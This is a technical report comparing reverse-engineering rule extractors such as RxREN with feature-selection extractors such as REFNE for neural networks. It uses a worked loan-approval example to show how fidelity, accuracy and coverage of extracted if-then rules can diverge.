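# Rule extraction by reverse engineering and by feature selection: outputs, cost and faithfulness

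## What rule extraction is and how the two strategies differ

Rule extraction is a group of machine-learning techniques that describe a trained model, usually a neural network, as if-then rules that a person can read. The techniques leave the model unchanged, and the rules give a simpler account of how its inputs lead to its outputs. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, takes a definition from Mark Craven's 1996 doctoral thesis, which calls for a description that "is comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Most of the difficulty is in producing rules that meet both requirements.

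Rule extraction is older than the current interest in explaining AI. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988 and count 81 distinct methods in the 89 papers they reviewed. One strategy, reverse engineering, starts with the model's answers and works back to the ranges of input values that go with each answer. Another, feature selection, starts with the inputs and searches for small combinations whose values are enough to determine the answer.

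### A classifier and its weights

A classifier is a function that takes a row of input values describing a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A training algorithm produces this function from many cases whose classes are known. It measures the error in the classifier's outputs and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce it.

A small loan model will serve as the example from here on. It has three inputs (income, debt and age) and two classes. It approves an applicant when income is at least 50 and debt is at most 40, and it ignores age. Eight people have applied:

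| Applicant | Income | Debt | Age | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 30 | approve |
| B | 60 | 30 | 50 | approve |
| C | 70 | 20 | 40 | approve |
| D | 55 | 35 | 60 | approve |
| E | 90 | 70 | 35 | reject |
| F | 65 | 60 | 45 | reject |
| G | 30 | 20 | 55 | reject |
| H | 20 | 80 | 25 | reject |

The example is artificial because the reader already knows the model's logic, which an extractor has to infer. This is useful because the reader can check any extracted rule against that logic.

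Suppose a feedforward network has learned this same behaviour. Its units are arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to the next layer. With three inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units each and one output unit, the network has 353 weights and biases. The thresholds 50 and 40 need not appear among them. The weights on age need not be zero either, even though age is irrelevant, because its effects along different paths can cancel out.

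*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, gives general reasons why reading a network's weights fails. The network's behaviour is spread over many parameters, and each layer transforms the previous layer's output, so a local change can interact with others in complex ways. Large networks can also rely on correlations in the data that predict the label but mean nothing to the people concerned. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add that many units together encode each concept, and each unit helps encode many concepts. A reader therefore learns very little from looking at one unit or one weight.

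### What comes out

An extracted rule has one or more conditions and a class. Stan and colleagues give a toy medical example: if age is over 60 and the patient smokes, then the risk is high. Each condition tests a single input, and the rule applies only when all its conditions hold. The ruleset is everything the extractor returns for one model. It may include a default class for cases that no rule covers, and an order, so that the first rule that applies determines the class. Without an order, two rules can apply to the same case and give different classes.

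Both strategies here produce plain if-then rules in which each condition tests one input. Some other extractors return a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from the root to a leaf amounts to one rule. Others return rules that require, say, any two of three conditions, or rules that test a weighted sum of inputs.

Rules can be hard to read. Stan and colleagues note that comprehension also depends on how many rules there are, how long they are, and whether the inputs have names that mean something to the reader. They also describe a trade-off in which compact rulesets miss unusual cases and large ones become unreadable.

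### Fidelity, accuracy and coverage

Take *N* cases. Write *M(x)* for the model's answer on case *x*, *R(x)* for the ruleset's answer and *y(x)* for the true label. Three shares then describe how the ruleset performs:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } R(x) = M(x)}{N}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } R(x) = y(x)}{N}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cases to which at least one rule applies}}{N}$$

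These match the formulas in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021), which calls accuracy "correctness" and coverage "completeness".

Fidelity and accuracy are easy to confuse, and a count on the eight applicants shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that an applicant would in fact repay a loan exactly when income is at least 60. Then A, B, C, E and F are good risks, and D, G and H are bad ones. The loan model gets D, E and F wrong, so its own accuracy is 5/8. Here are three rulesets, written by hand for the purpose, each with "reject" as the default class:

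| Rule for approval | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| income at least 50 and debt at most 40 | 5/8 | 8/8 |
| income at least 60 | 8/8 | 5/8 |
| income at least 60 and debt at least 60 | 5/8 | 2/8 |

The first ruleset reproduces the model's decisions, including its errors. The second predicts repayment perfectly but differs from the model on three of the eight applicants. The third has the same accuracy as the model, but the two agree only on applicants G and H, and the ruleset approves heavily indebted people, which the model never does. Equal accuracy is therefore not evidence that a ruleset and a model work alike.

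The two accuracies do put limits on fidelity. Wherever the model and the ruleset are both right, they agree; wherever exactly one of them is right, they disagree. Writing $a_M$ and $a_R$ for the accuracy of the model and of the ruleset on the same cases, it follows that

$$a_M + a_R - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a_M - a_R|.$$

If the model and the extracted rules are both 95% accurate, fidelity is at least 90%, and the distinction between accuracy and fidelity hardly matters. If both are 75% accurate, fidelity could be anything from 50% to 100%. Readers can work out the same bounds when a paper reports only accuracy.

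Extracted rules can match the network more often than they match the true labels, or less often. In Vilone and Longo's tests, one extractor's rules for US census data matched the network on 98% of cases and the true labels on 81%, while another's rules for brain-signal data matched the network on 34% and the true labels on 55%.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, named this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, explains that when the model gets a case wrong, a rule can match the model or the truth but not both, so improving one measure on those cases worsens the other. Zhou recommends choosing between the measures according to what the rules are for. Fidelity should be the goal if the aim is to keep the network and understand it. Someone who wants to replace the network with readable rules should instead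 pursue accuracy and use the network as a means of producing them. Several researchers have found that extracted rules did better than the original network on unseen cases.

For that second purpose, Bewley even counts it as a bad result if the rules outperform the model, because they may hide its weaknesses. In the loan example, a lender who studied the "income at least 60" ruleset would not learn that the model turns away E and F, both of whom would have repaid. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), which defines fidelity in the same way, also ranks it above accuracy when the aim is to approximate a model. This report therefore uses fidelity to measure faithfulness.

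One weakness of fidelity is that it depends on the cases used to measure it, so a fidelity figure means little unless the set of cases or their distribution is stated. For example, a ruleset that approves anyone with debt of at most 40 and rejects everyone else disagrees with the model on only one of the eight applicants, G, so its fidelity is 7/8. On a group made up entirely of people like G, with low incomes and small debts, its fidelity would be zero. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* addresses this with a second definition of fidelity, the probability that the ruleset and the model agree on a case drawn from a stated distribution.

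Without its default class, the "income at least 60" ruleset has one rule, which applies to A, B, C, E and F, so its coverage is 5/8. Fidelity falls from 5/8 to 3/8 because the ruleset no longer gives an answer for G and H. If a missing answer counts as a disagreement, fidelity can never exceed coverage. Leaving the unreached applicants out of the count would instead give a fidelity of 3/5. Restoring the default class gives every applicant an answer but adds no knowledge about the model, so a ruleset that answers every case may still explain few of them.

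### Asking the model or opening it

An extractor can get information about a model by querying it, which means running it on an input and recording the output, or by reading its weights. Surveys since the 1990s have called query-only methods "pedagogical", weight-reading methods "decompositional", and mixtures of the two "eclectic".

A query can use a real case or an invented one. For example, an extractor can run the loan model on applicant A, then on an invented applicant with the same income and debt but an age of 60. If the output is unchanged, that is a small piece of evidence that age does not matter. A query-only extractor cannot test every possible case. Even with whole numbers only, incomes and debts from 0 to 100 and ages from 18 to 80 make 642,663 possible applicants, and every further input multiplies the total. The extractor has to select some cases and generalise from the results.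 *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, a program that does this to grow a decision tree approximating the network. A simple model trained to copy a complex one in this way is called a surrogate.

A weight-reading extractor works through the network unit by unit. In the common version that El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe, it looks for combinations of incoming values that are enough to switch a unit on and writes each combination as a rule. It then merges the rules of successive layers into rules that link the network's inputs to its output. A unit with *n* on-off inputs has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to examine, about a million for 20 inputs. The procedure also treats each hidden unit as either on or off and as meaningful by itself, although networks spread a concept over many units.

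Query-only methods avoid both problems and also work on models other than neural networks. Hailesilassie considers them more promising for deep networks because the number of hidden layers does not affect them. However, they rely only on the model's outputs for the inputs they submit. Vilone and Longo classify the best-known extractors of both strategies, RxREN for reverse engineering and REFNE for feature selection, as query-only, so the two strategies do not differ in their access to the weights.

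### Two questions to put to a model

A reverse-engineering extractor finds which input values go with each class. It sorts cases by the class the model assigns them, looks at the range of values that each input takes within a class, and writes those ranges as conditions. Hailesilassie uses "reverse engineering" to mean analysing the output to trace back the components that caused it, rather than taking the network apart.

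A feature-selection extractor looks for small sets of inputs whose values determine the class. It tests single inputs, then pairs, then larger combinations. Each combination of values that always occurs with the same class becomes a rule.

The answers to these questions differ in logic. A range describes what the members of a class have in common. For example, every applicant the loan model approves has a debt of 40 or less, but applicant G, with a debt of 20, was not approved. A combination of values that determines the class is a stronger finding, because those values suffice whatever the other inputs are. Both kinds of finding become conditions in an if-then rule, and a reader cannot tell from the rule which kind it is based on.

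The two strategies overlap. RxREN (Rule Extraction by Reverse Engineering) removes inputs one at a time and counts the additional errors, a process that Vilone and Longo say "can be seen as a feature selection approach". El Mekkaoui and colleagues sort extraction methods by technique and put RxREN among the attribution methods, which work out how much each input affects the output. That group also includes indices of how sensitive an output is to each input. They put most methods that search for combinations of inputs in another group, "explore & test". Feature-selection extractors can also produce rules that contain ranges, as reverse engineering does, because they first have to cut any continuous input, such as income, into intervals, a step called discretisation.

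The two strategies are better distinguished by how they derive a rule than by whether they select inputs or produce ranges, since either strategy can do both. A reverse-engineering extractor, such as RxREN, reads off a range for each input from the cases in a class and then joins the ranges together, even if it discarded some inputs beforehand. A feature-selection extractor, such as REFNE, searches for combinations of values that pass a test for determining the class, even if some of those values are intervals.

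## How reverse-engineering extractors work

Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar published RxREN in 2012 to extract short rules from a trained network. RxREN switches off an input and takes the ranges in its rules from the cases that change class. Zilke's master's thesis, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, gives pseudo-code for the whole procedure.

### Removing one input at a time

RxREN runs the network on every training case unchanged, then again with one input set to 0. An input of 0 adds nothing to any unit's weighted sum, so this has the same effect as cutting the input's connections but needs no access to the weights.

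Write $x_{i \to 0}$ for case *x* with input *i* set to 0. The cases whose answer depends on input *i*, in this sense, are

$$E_i = \{x : M(x_{i \to 0}) \neq M(x)\}, \qquad n_i = \text{number of cases in } E_i.$$

For the loan model and its eight applicants, the counts are:

| Input set to 0 | Applicants whose answer changes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A, B, C, D (approve becomes reject) | 4 |
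| Debt | E, F (reject becomes approve) | 2 |
| Age | none | 0 |

The next step is to remove the inputs that hardly matter. Chakraborty, Biswas and Purkayastha (2018), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Network Using Input Data Ranges Recursively*, reuse this step in their own extractor, ERENNR, and describe it in detail. They find the smallest count, $\theta = \min_i n_i$, remove every input whose count equals $\theta$, and measure the network's accuracy on the training cases again. They repeat this until accuracy falls, then undo the last removal. Vilone and Longo describe a looser test for RxREN, which lets accuracy fall by up to 1% from the original network's.

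For now, we treat the loan model's own answers as the true labels, so its accuracy starts at 8/8. Age has the smallest count, 0, and removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. In the second round, debt has the smallest count. Without debt, the model would approve E and F and accuracy would fall to 6/8, which fails both versions of the test, so income and debt stay.

On a larger dataset of 10,000 cases, the 1% allowance permits 100 extra errors. If all 100 fall on one small group of people, the extractor can discard the input that decides that group's cases.

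Counting one input at a time also fails when two inputs can substitute for each other. Suppose a model approves anyone with an income or savings of at least 50, and everyone in the training data who has one also has the other. Removing either input changes no answers, because the other still leads to approval. Both counts are therefore 0, as is the count for age, which the model doesn't use. ERENNR's version removes all three inputs together, accuracy falls sharply, and the pruning stops with age still in place. Worse, RxREN has no cases from which to take its ranges, because it uses only those whose answers changed.

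The two descriptions also differ on which cases to count, which can change which inputs are kept. Zilke's pseudo-code compares the network's outputs with and without the input on all training cases. Chakraborty and colleagues look only at cases that the network classifies correctly. If, as assumed earlier, an applicant repays exactly when income is at least 60, the loan model is right only about A, B, C, G and H. Setting debt to 0 changes none of those five outputs, so debt is removed along with age. Accuracy against the true labels rises from 5/8 to 7/8, so the removal passes the accuracy test. No rule extracted afterwards can include debt, even though the model rejects E and F because of it.

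This is an instance of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma within the algorithm. Counting changes in the model's own answers, as Zilke's pseudo-code does, takes E and F into account, although an accuracy test against the true labels could still discard debt later. Working implementations would help settle such differences, but Zilke found only TREPAN's among the extractors he reviewed. The rest of the example uses the model's own answers as the labels.

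### From changed cases to rules

For each remaining input, RxREN sorts the changed cases by class and takes the lowest and highest value of the input within each class. Let $E_{ik}$ be the cases in $E_i$ that belong to class *k*, and $n_{ik}$ their number. The results go into a range matrix, with one row per input and one column per class:

$$D_{ik} = \begin{cases} [L_{ik},\, U_{ik}] & \text{if } n_{ik} > \alpha\, n_i \\ \text{empty} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

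Here $L_{ik}$ and $U_{ik}$ are the lowest and highest values of input *i* among the cases in $E_{ik}$. A class gets a range on an input only if it has more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the changed cases for that input. RE-Re-RX, a later extractor that keeps this condition, sets $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5. At most one class can have a range on any given input when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and at most nine can when it is 0.1. This is restrictive when the model has to distinguish many classes, such as the 26 letters of the alphabet.

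In the loan example all four cases that change without income are approvals, with incomes from 55 to 80. Both cases that change without debt are rejections, with debts of 60 and 70. The range matrix is:

| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 55 to 80 | empty |
| Debt | empty | 60 to 70 |

Applicants G and H do not affect these ranges. Both have a low income, so the model still rejects them whichever input the extractor removes. Zilke notes that such cases affect the rules only in the final adjustment step.

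RxREN then writes one rule per class by joining the ranges in that class's column with "and":

$$\text{if } L_{1k} \le x_1 \le U_{1k} \text{ and } L_{2k} \le x_2 \le U_{2k} \text{ and } \ldots \text{ then class } k.$$

Each column here holds a single range, so the two rules are short: "if income is 55 to 80, approve" and "if debt is 60 to 70, reject". The default class is "reject".

Both rules apply to applicant F, who has an income of 65 and a debt of 60, so their order matters. With the debt rule first, the ruleset rejects E and F, approves A to D on income, and leaves G and H to the default. It matches the model on all 8 applicants. With the income rule first, it approves F, whom the model rejects, and matches on 7 of 8.

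ERENNR puts the rule that covers the most inputs first, which does not settle the order here because each rule covers one input. RE-Re-RX writes its ruleset as a chain of "if" and "else if", with a final "else" for the last class, so a model with two classes gets one rule and a default. "Approve if income is 55 to 80, else reject" matches the model on 7 of 8 applicants, and "reject if debt is 60 to 70, else approve" matches it on 6 of 8. Matching all 8 therefore requires both rules, a default, and the right order.

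Two clean-up steps follow. RxREN first deletes parts of the ruleset whose removal has little effect. RE-Re-RX tests each condition separately and deletes it if accuracy stays the same or improves without it. If the debt rule comes first, both loan conditions are kept, because the ruleset would approve G and H without the income condition and reject everybody without the debt condition. If the income rule comes first, the debt rule assigns the same class as the default, so the extractor can delete it without changing any decisions.

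The last step moves the limits of the remaining ranges, this time using all the training data, and keeps changes that improve accuracy. This can trim a range that a few unusual cases have stretched, but it cannot fix the income-first ruleset. F's income of 65 lies between B's 60 and C's 70, and the model approves both B and C, so no single income range can include them and leave F out.

### Why the rules fail on new applicants

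Two more people apply for a loan, and the rules get both of them wrong, in either order:

| Income | Debt | Age | Model's answer | Ruleset's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 50 | 30 | reject | approve |
| 95 | 10 | 30 | approve | reject |

The model rejects the first applicant because their debt of 50 is over its limit of 40. The extracted debt rule starts at 60, the lowest debt among the cases that changed, so it doesn't cover this applicant and the income rule approves them. The second applicant earns more than anyone the model approved in the original eight, which puts them outside the income rule's range. That range stops at 80 because A earns 80, although the model has no cutoff there.

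The limits in the rules therefore depend on who happened to apply. The model's own thresholds, 50 and 40, appear nowhere in the ruleset. A reader could easily take "income 55 to 80" to mean that the model penalizes high earners.

There are 10,201 combinations of whole-number incomes and debts from 0 to 100 (age can be ignored). With the debt rule first, the ruleset gives the same decision as the model on 7,902 of them, a fidelity of 77%. Rejecting everybody would match the model on 8,110, or almost 80%. So a ruleset with perfect fidelity on the eight applicants does worse on this wider set than one that contains no information about the model. Real applicants would not be spread evenly across these combinations, and eight cases is very few, but the example shows that perfect fidelity on the extraction data does not guarantee high fidelity on other data.

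More training cases would correct the ranges, but fidelity would still depend on the order of the rules. If the training cases included all 10,201 combinations, the ranges would widen to "income 50 to 100, approve" and "debt 41 to 100, reject". With the debt rule first, the ruleset would then reproduce the model exactly. With the income rule first, it would approve everyone with an income of at least 50, whatever their debt, and fidelity would be 70%, lower than the 75% that the same order achieves with ranges from the original eight cases.

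#### Inputs that work in combination

Rules about single inputs can express the loan model, which has a simple structure, but other models are harder to express this way. One example is a network that computes XOR, answering "yes" when exactly one of its two on-off inputs is on. Setting the first input to 0 changes the answer when only that input is on (originally a "yes") and when both are on (originally a "no"). The first input is 1 in both cases, so the range matrix holds the value 1 for both classes. The same happens with the second input, so RxREN's initial rules are "if both inputs are 1, yes" and "if both inputs are 1, no".

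The conditions are identical, and the "yes" rule is wrong about the only case it covers. Deleting conditions or moving limits cannot fully fix this, because neither class fits into a single range per input, and one rule plus a default can match at most three of the four cases. Zilke based his own extractor, DeepRED, on a method that works through the hidden layers, partly because such a method should in theory handle XOR. He adopted RxREN's input removal as an optional first stage, since it works with any extractor.

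Comparisons between inputs cause similar trouble. Zilke's example is $i_1 \ge i_2$, which the simplest possible network computes with a weight of 1 on the first input and −1 on the second. A rule built from ranges describes a rectangle, but the boundary here is a diagonal line. If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best that one rule and a default can do is "$i_1$ at least 1/3 and $i_2$ at most 2/3", which agrees with the network on 5/6 of cases. A decision tree can get closer by approximating the diagonal with steps, but Zilke points out that in the worst case it needs a separate cut for every training example. The resulting rules have high fidelity on the training data, but there are too many to read easily.

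#### What a zero means

Setting an input to 0 can also distort the extracted rules because it can create unrealistic cases. In the loan example, it creates some applicants with no income and others aged 0. The loan model follows a fixed formula, so its outputs for these applicants are predictable, but a trained network's training doesn't determine its output for a borrower aged 0 who earns 80,000 a year. The network might ignore age between 18 and 80 and still respond to an age of 0. The extractor would then keep age and write a condition on it.

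The meaning of 0 depends on how the developers prepared the data, too. They often shift each input so that its average becomes 0, and removing an input then amounts to giving everyone the average value. Among the eight applicants the average income is 58.75 and the average debt 40.625. If everyone has the average income, only G's answer changes, from reject to approve. If everyone has the average debt, which is just over the model's limit, A, B, C and D all change from approve to reject. In the original units, the extractor now produces these rules:

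- if income is 30, reject
- if debt is 10 to 35, approve

With "reject" as the default and the income rule first, this ruleset also matches the model on all 8 applicants, and it gets the two new applicants right. But it approves someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, whom the model rejects. The model and the people are the same as before, but changing the meaning of 0 has turned income from a reason for approval into a reason for rejection. A reader therefore cannot tell from either ruleset alone which inputs count in a person's favour.

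### RxNCM and RE-Re-RX

One problem with RxREN's ranges is that they are based on so few cases. *Rule Extraction from Training Data Using Neural Network* (Biswas, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) introduces RxNCM, a modified version of RxREN that uses correctly classified cases as well as misclassified ones.

On the broadest reading of this, every case the network gets right contributes to the range for its class. For the loan model, the approved applicants then give an income range of 55 to 80 and a debt range of 10 to 35. The rule becomes "if income is 55 to 80 and debt is 10 to 35, approve; otherwise reject", which matches the model on all eight applicants. This rule is better than RxREN's because it combines income and debt, as the model does. It correctly rejects the new applicant with a debt of 50, but it still rejects the one with an income of 95 because its limits come from observed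 cases.

The extracted rule has 86% fidelity on the square of 10,201 combinations, and its only errors are rejections of people whom the model approves. It never makes the opposite error because the model's approval region is a rectangle in income and debt, which contains any box drawn around approved applicants. If the boundary were diagonal, the corners of such a box could extend into the rejected region.

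RE-Re-RX also uses both kinds of case. *Recursive Rule Extraction from NN using Reverse Engineering Technique* (Chakraborty, Biswas and Purkayastha, 2018) develops it from an older extractor, Re-RX, which tests a weighted sum of the continuous inputs. RE-Re-RX uses ranges for these inputs instead. Ranges are easier to read and, according to the developers, cope better with nonlinear data.

Its description suggests a narrower choice of correctly classified cases. For each input, it takes the cases the network misclassifies without that input and adds those the network classifies correctly with only that input. With income alone, the loan model classifies A, B, C, D, G and H correctly. With debt alone and income at 0, it rejects everyone, which is correct for E, F, G and H. At a support fraction of 0.1, the ranges give "if income is 20 to 30 and debt is 20 to 80, reject" and "if income is 55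 to 80, approve". With "reject" as the default, these rules approve F by mistake whichever rule comes first, and match the model on 7 of 8 cases. Adding cases therefore improves the rules only if the added cases show how the inputs combine.

RE-Re-RX passes discrete inputs, such as marital status, to C4.5, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, and turns the tree's branches into rules. If a rule has enough support (the share of cases it covers) but makes too many errors, RE-Re-RX repeats the whole process for that rule with discrete inputs the rule has not used. When no discrete inputs remain, it adds ranges on the continuous ones.

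One example uses data on credit applications, with six continuous inputs and 41 on-off ones. Pruning leaves three continuous inputs and seven on-off ones, and C4.5 produces a first set of rules from the on-off inputs. Three of these rules exceed the 2% thresholds for both support and error. One of them covers 96 applicants, so the extractor trains another network on those applicants and uses C4.5 to split them further. One of the resulting rules covers 65 applicants and again makes too many errors, so the extractor repeats the process. It finally derives ranges from the 59 applicants whom the latest network classifies correctly.

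This recursion may make the rules less faithful to the original network, a problem RxREN avoids. RxREN's ranges describe how one network responds when an input is removed. RE-Re-RX's deeper rules describe other networks, which it trains on subsets of the data, and the original network may treat those subsets differently. RE-Re-RX also prunes its networks by removing connections with small weights and retraining, so it cannot work by queries alone. It is closer to a rule learner that uses neural networks as tools than to a method for describing a finished model, so it is better suited to replacing the network than to explaining it.

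ERENNR finds input ranges for each hidden unit. It retrains the pruned network so that each hidden unit outputs either 1 or −1, and records the range of every input for each of that unit's two outputs. It then lists the combinations of hidden outputs that occur with only one class, and replaces each hidden output with its input ranges.

The last replacement produces wider input ranges than the hidden units' outputs imply. For each input, ERENNR takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit across the hidden units. Suppose one unit's output corresponds to incomes of 50 to 80 and another's to incomes of 20 to 60. A case that produces both outputs must have an income between 50 and 60, but the combined rule allows anything from 20 to 80. ERENNR can later delete conditions and split a rule that makes too many errors, so the final ruleset may be tighter.

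### Growing a region around a case

Newer methods set the limits of each input's range by querying the model. They start from one case and widen each range as long as the model's output stays the same. The idea dates from the 1990s, when Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis grew intervals around an example and checked each extension against the network (the section on exact methods covers such checks).

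Asano and Chun (2021), in *Post-hoc Explanation using a Mimic Rule for Numerical Data*, define a "mimic rule" as one that behaves like the model within its own region, and they look for the largest such region. Vilone and Longo describe the method, called Mimic Rule Explanation, as selecting typical cases from across the input space and altering each one to find the surrounding region where the model's answer stays the same. Each region becomes a rule with one range per input.

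A simple version of this works very well on the loan model. Suppose it starts from applicant B, who has an income of 60 and a debt of 30. The model's answer stays the same for incomes from 50 to 100, the top of the scale, and for debts from 0 to 40. The resulting rule, "if income is 50 to 100 and debt is 0 to 40, approve", contains the model's real thresholds. Starting from F gives "if debt is 41 to 100, reject", and starting from G gives "if income is 0 to 49, reject". These three starting cases are enough to recover the whole model, whereas RxREN had eight cases and found neither threshold.

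The loan model's boundaries run parallel to the axes, which makes this easy. Suppose instead that a model approves anyone whose income is at least as large as their debt. For an applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 30, income alone can fall to 30, or debt alone can rise to 70, without changing the answer. The box that combines those limits includes someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 60, whom this model rejects. An extractor therefore has to test points inside the box as well as along its axes, and a finite number of queries can still miss a region where the answer differs.

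In their own experiments, Asano and Chun found that mimic rules often improved local fidelity, meaning agreement with the model near the case being explained. They also reported higher correctness than an earlier rule-based method. Both results concern individual explanations, and agreement near each case does not guarantee that a collection of such rules will cover the input space.

In later work, *Post-hoc Global Explanation using Hypersphere Sets*, Asano and Chun (2022) approximate the whole region that a model assigns to a class, from inside and from outside, using sets of spheres. The inner approximation is meant to contain only cases of the class, and the outer one all of them. A user can then see where the answer is settled and where the approximation leaves it open, which a single set of ranges does not show. However, a sphere in many dimensions is much harder to read than a rule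 such as "income is at least 50".

*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) describes RaMiCo, which also works from changes in the model's answer. Instead of growing regions, RaMiCo pairs cases from different classes and copies one value at a time from one case into the other. Whenever a copied value changes the model's answer, it records the old value, the new value and the two classes. It then averages the records for each input and each change of class. The resulting rule describes a change, for instance that raising age from about 30 to about 35 moves a case from class 0 to class 1.

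This resembles RxREN's removal step but uses a value from a real case instead of 0. Giving applicant A either applicant H's income of 20 or H's debt of 80 turns an approval into a rejection. Each value comes from a real person, but the combination may still be unrealistic. Gagliardi and colleagues acknowledge this and score each altered case with an isolation forest, an algorithm that detects outliers. Each rule then gets an average plausibility score, so readers can at least see which rules are based on unusual cases.

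Like RxREN, RaMiCo handles combinations of features poorly. In the other direction, giving H the income of A leaves H's debt at 80, and giving H the debt of A leaves H's income at 20. The model rejects H both times. H needs both changes to be approved, so this pair yields no record of what would get H approved. Gagliardi and colleagues accept that single swaps may fail to explain the difference between two cases, and chose them to keep the rules short. To explain an individual case, RaMiCo gathers the rules from its nearest neighbours and applies them together, which recovers some of the joint effects.

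The choice of pairs also strongly affects the rules. Gagliardi and colleagues compared pairs near the boundary between classes, pairs of central cases and random pairs. On US census data, 73.1% of the rules from random pairs did not appear among the rules from boundary pairs, and at least 30% of the rules from each source were missed by another. Central cases gave the most plausible swaps. RaMiCo combines all three sources because of these differences. Its developers report competitive fidelity, but they define fidelity differently, as the share of cases in which making the changes a rule prescribes moves the model's answer to the predicted class. A method could score highly on that measure without being able to predict how the model classifies a new applicant.

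## How feature-selection extractors work

Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003) developed REFNE (Rule Extraction From Neural Network Ensemble) to explain ensembles, which are groups of neural networks that classify each case together, for instance by voting. An ensemble often predicts better than a single network but is even harder to interpret. REFNE only queries the model, so it also works on single networks and other classifiers.

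### How REFNE searches

According to Vilone and Longo, REFNE first replaces the true labels in the training data with the model's own answers. The rules are therefore meant to reproduce the model's mistakes too. REFNE then adds invented cases. For each one, it draws a random value for every input from that input's range, runs the model on the result and records the answer. Zhou and colleagues thought doubling the training set in this way was enough.

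Call the enlarged set of cases *S*. Let *A* be one or more conditions, and let $S_A$ be the cases in *S* that meet all of them. REFNE writes the rule "if *A*, then class *k*" when

$$S_A \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad M(x) = k \text{ for every } x \in S_A.$$

REFNE starts with categorical inputs, such as marital status, which have a fixed list of possible values. It picks one at random and checks whether all the cases with a given value have the same answer. When single inputs produce no more rules, it tries pairs, then triples. It limits rules to three conditions because Zhou and colleagues thought people could not understand longer ones. After the categorical inputs, it discretises the continuous ones and searches them in the same way. The search ends when every case has a rule or REFNE can find no more rules.

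REFNE also discards any rule whose fidelity is below a user-set threshold. A rule that has passed the test above already agrees with the model on every case in $S_A$, so the fidelity check can reject it only if the check includes cases outside $S_A$.

The invented cases guard against rules based on coincidences in the training data. Suppose the loan applicants also state whether they have a job. The model doesn't use this input, but every unemployed applicant in the data happens to have a low income. REFNE tests categorical inputs first, so without the invented cases it would produce the rule "if unemployed, reject" before testing income. One invented unemployed applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 10 is enough to rule this out, because the model approves that applicant.

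Testing combinations also solves the XOR problem, on which RxREN fails. Neither input determines the answer alone, but each of the four pairs of values does, so REFNE can write four correct rules with two conditions each. REFNE can still fail when the answer depends on more than three inputs, because it limits rules to three conditions. If a model answers "yes" when an odd number of four on-off inputs are on, no three inputs determine the answer, and REFNE finds no rules. Vilone and Longo found a similar failure on a chess dataset with six inputs. Only a few combinations of three inputs determined the answer, and none of those passed a fidelity threshold of 50%.

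REFNE's rules follow the ensemble closely under some settings and predict the true labels better than the ensemble does under others. Having to choose between these settings led Zhou to describe the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. A related method, C4.5Rule-PANE, also relabels the data and adds invented cases, but it then runs the C4.5 rule learner on the result. Any difference between the two methods' rules for the same model therefore comes mainly from how they search for rules.

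### Three rules for the loan model

All three loan inputs are continuous, so REFNE has to discretise them before it can find anything. Suppose it cuts income at 50 and debt at 40, leaves age as one interval, and uses only the eight applicants, with no invented cases:

| Conditions | Applicants | Model's answers | Rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 50 | G, H | reject | yes |
| Income at least 50 | A, B, C, D, E, F | both | no |
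| Debt above 40 | E, F, H | reject | yes |
| Debt at most 40 | A, B, C, D, G | both | no |
| Income at least 50 and debt at most 40 | A, B, C, D | approve | yes |

The search stops there because every applicant now has a rule. The three rules match the model on every possible applicant, including these eight, so their fidelity is 100% on any set of cases. They also need no default class.

The order of the rules doesn't matter either. Two rules apply to H, but both give the same class. Correct rules can't conflict, because each one guarantees the model's answer for every case that meets its conditions. RxREN's two loan rules, by contrast, conflicted over F. If a feature-selection extractor produces rules that conflict, at least one of them is false.

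This success depends on the cuts, which here come from the model's thresholds. The eight applicants alone would not be enough to determine them, because any income cut above 30 and up to 55 separates G and H from the others equally well.

#### A false rule about age

Now suppose that REFNE cuts debt at 65 instead of 40, keeps the income cut at 50, and also cuts age at 40. Two single conditions still pass the test: "income below 50, reject" covers G and H, and "debt above 65, reject" covers E and H. The pair of high income and debt up to 65 no longer works, because F's debt of 60 now falls in the same interval as the debts of A to D.

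REFNE finds another pair of conditions that gives a rule, "if debt is up to 65 and age is up to 40, approve", because only A and C meet both conditions and the model approves them. The rule is false, since the model ignores age, but none of the eight cases contradicts it. Triples add no new rules. B, D and F all have a high income, a debt up to 65 and an age over 40, but the model approves B and D and rejects F. These three applicants are left without a rule, and coverage falls to 5/8.

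One query is enough to show that the rule is false. An applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 60 and an age of 30 meets both of its conditions, but the model rejects them for their debt. The ruleset also contradicts itself. For a 30-year-old with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, the income rule gives "reject" and the age rule gives "approve", so one of the two must be wrong.

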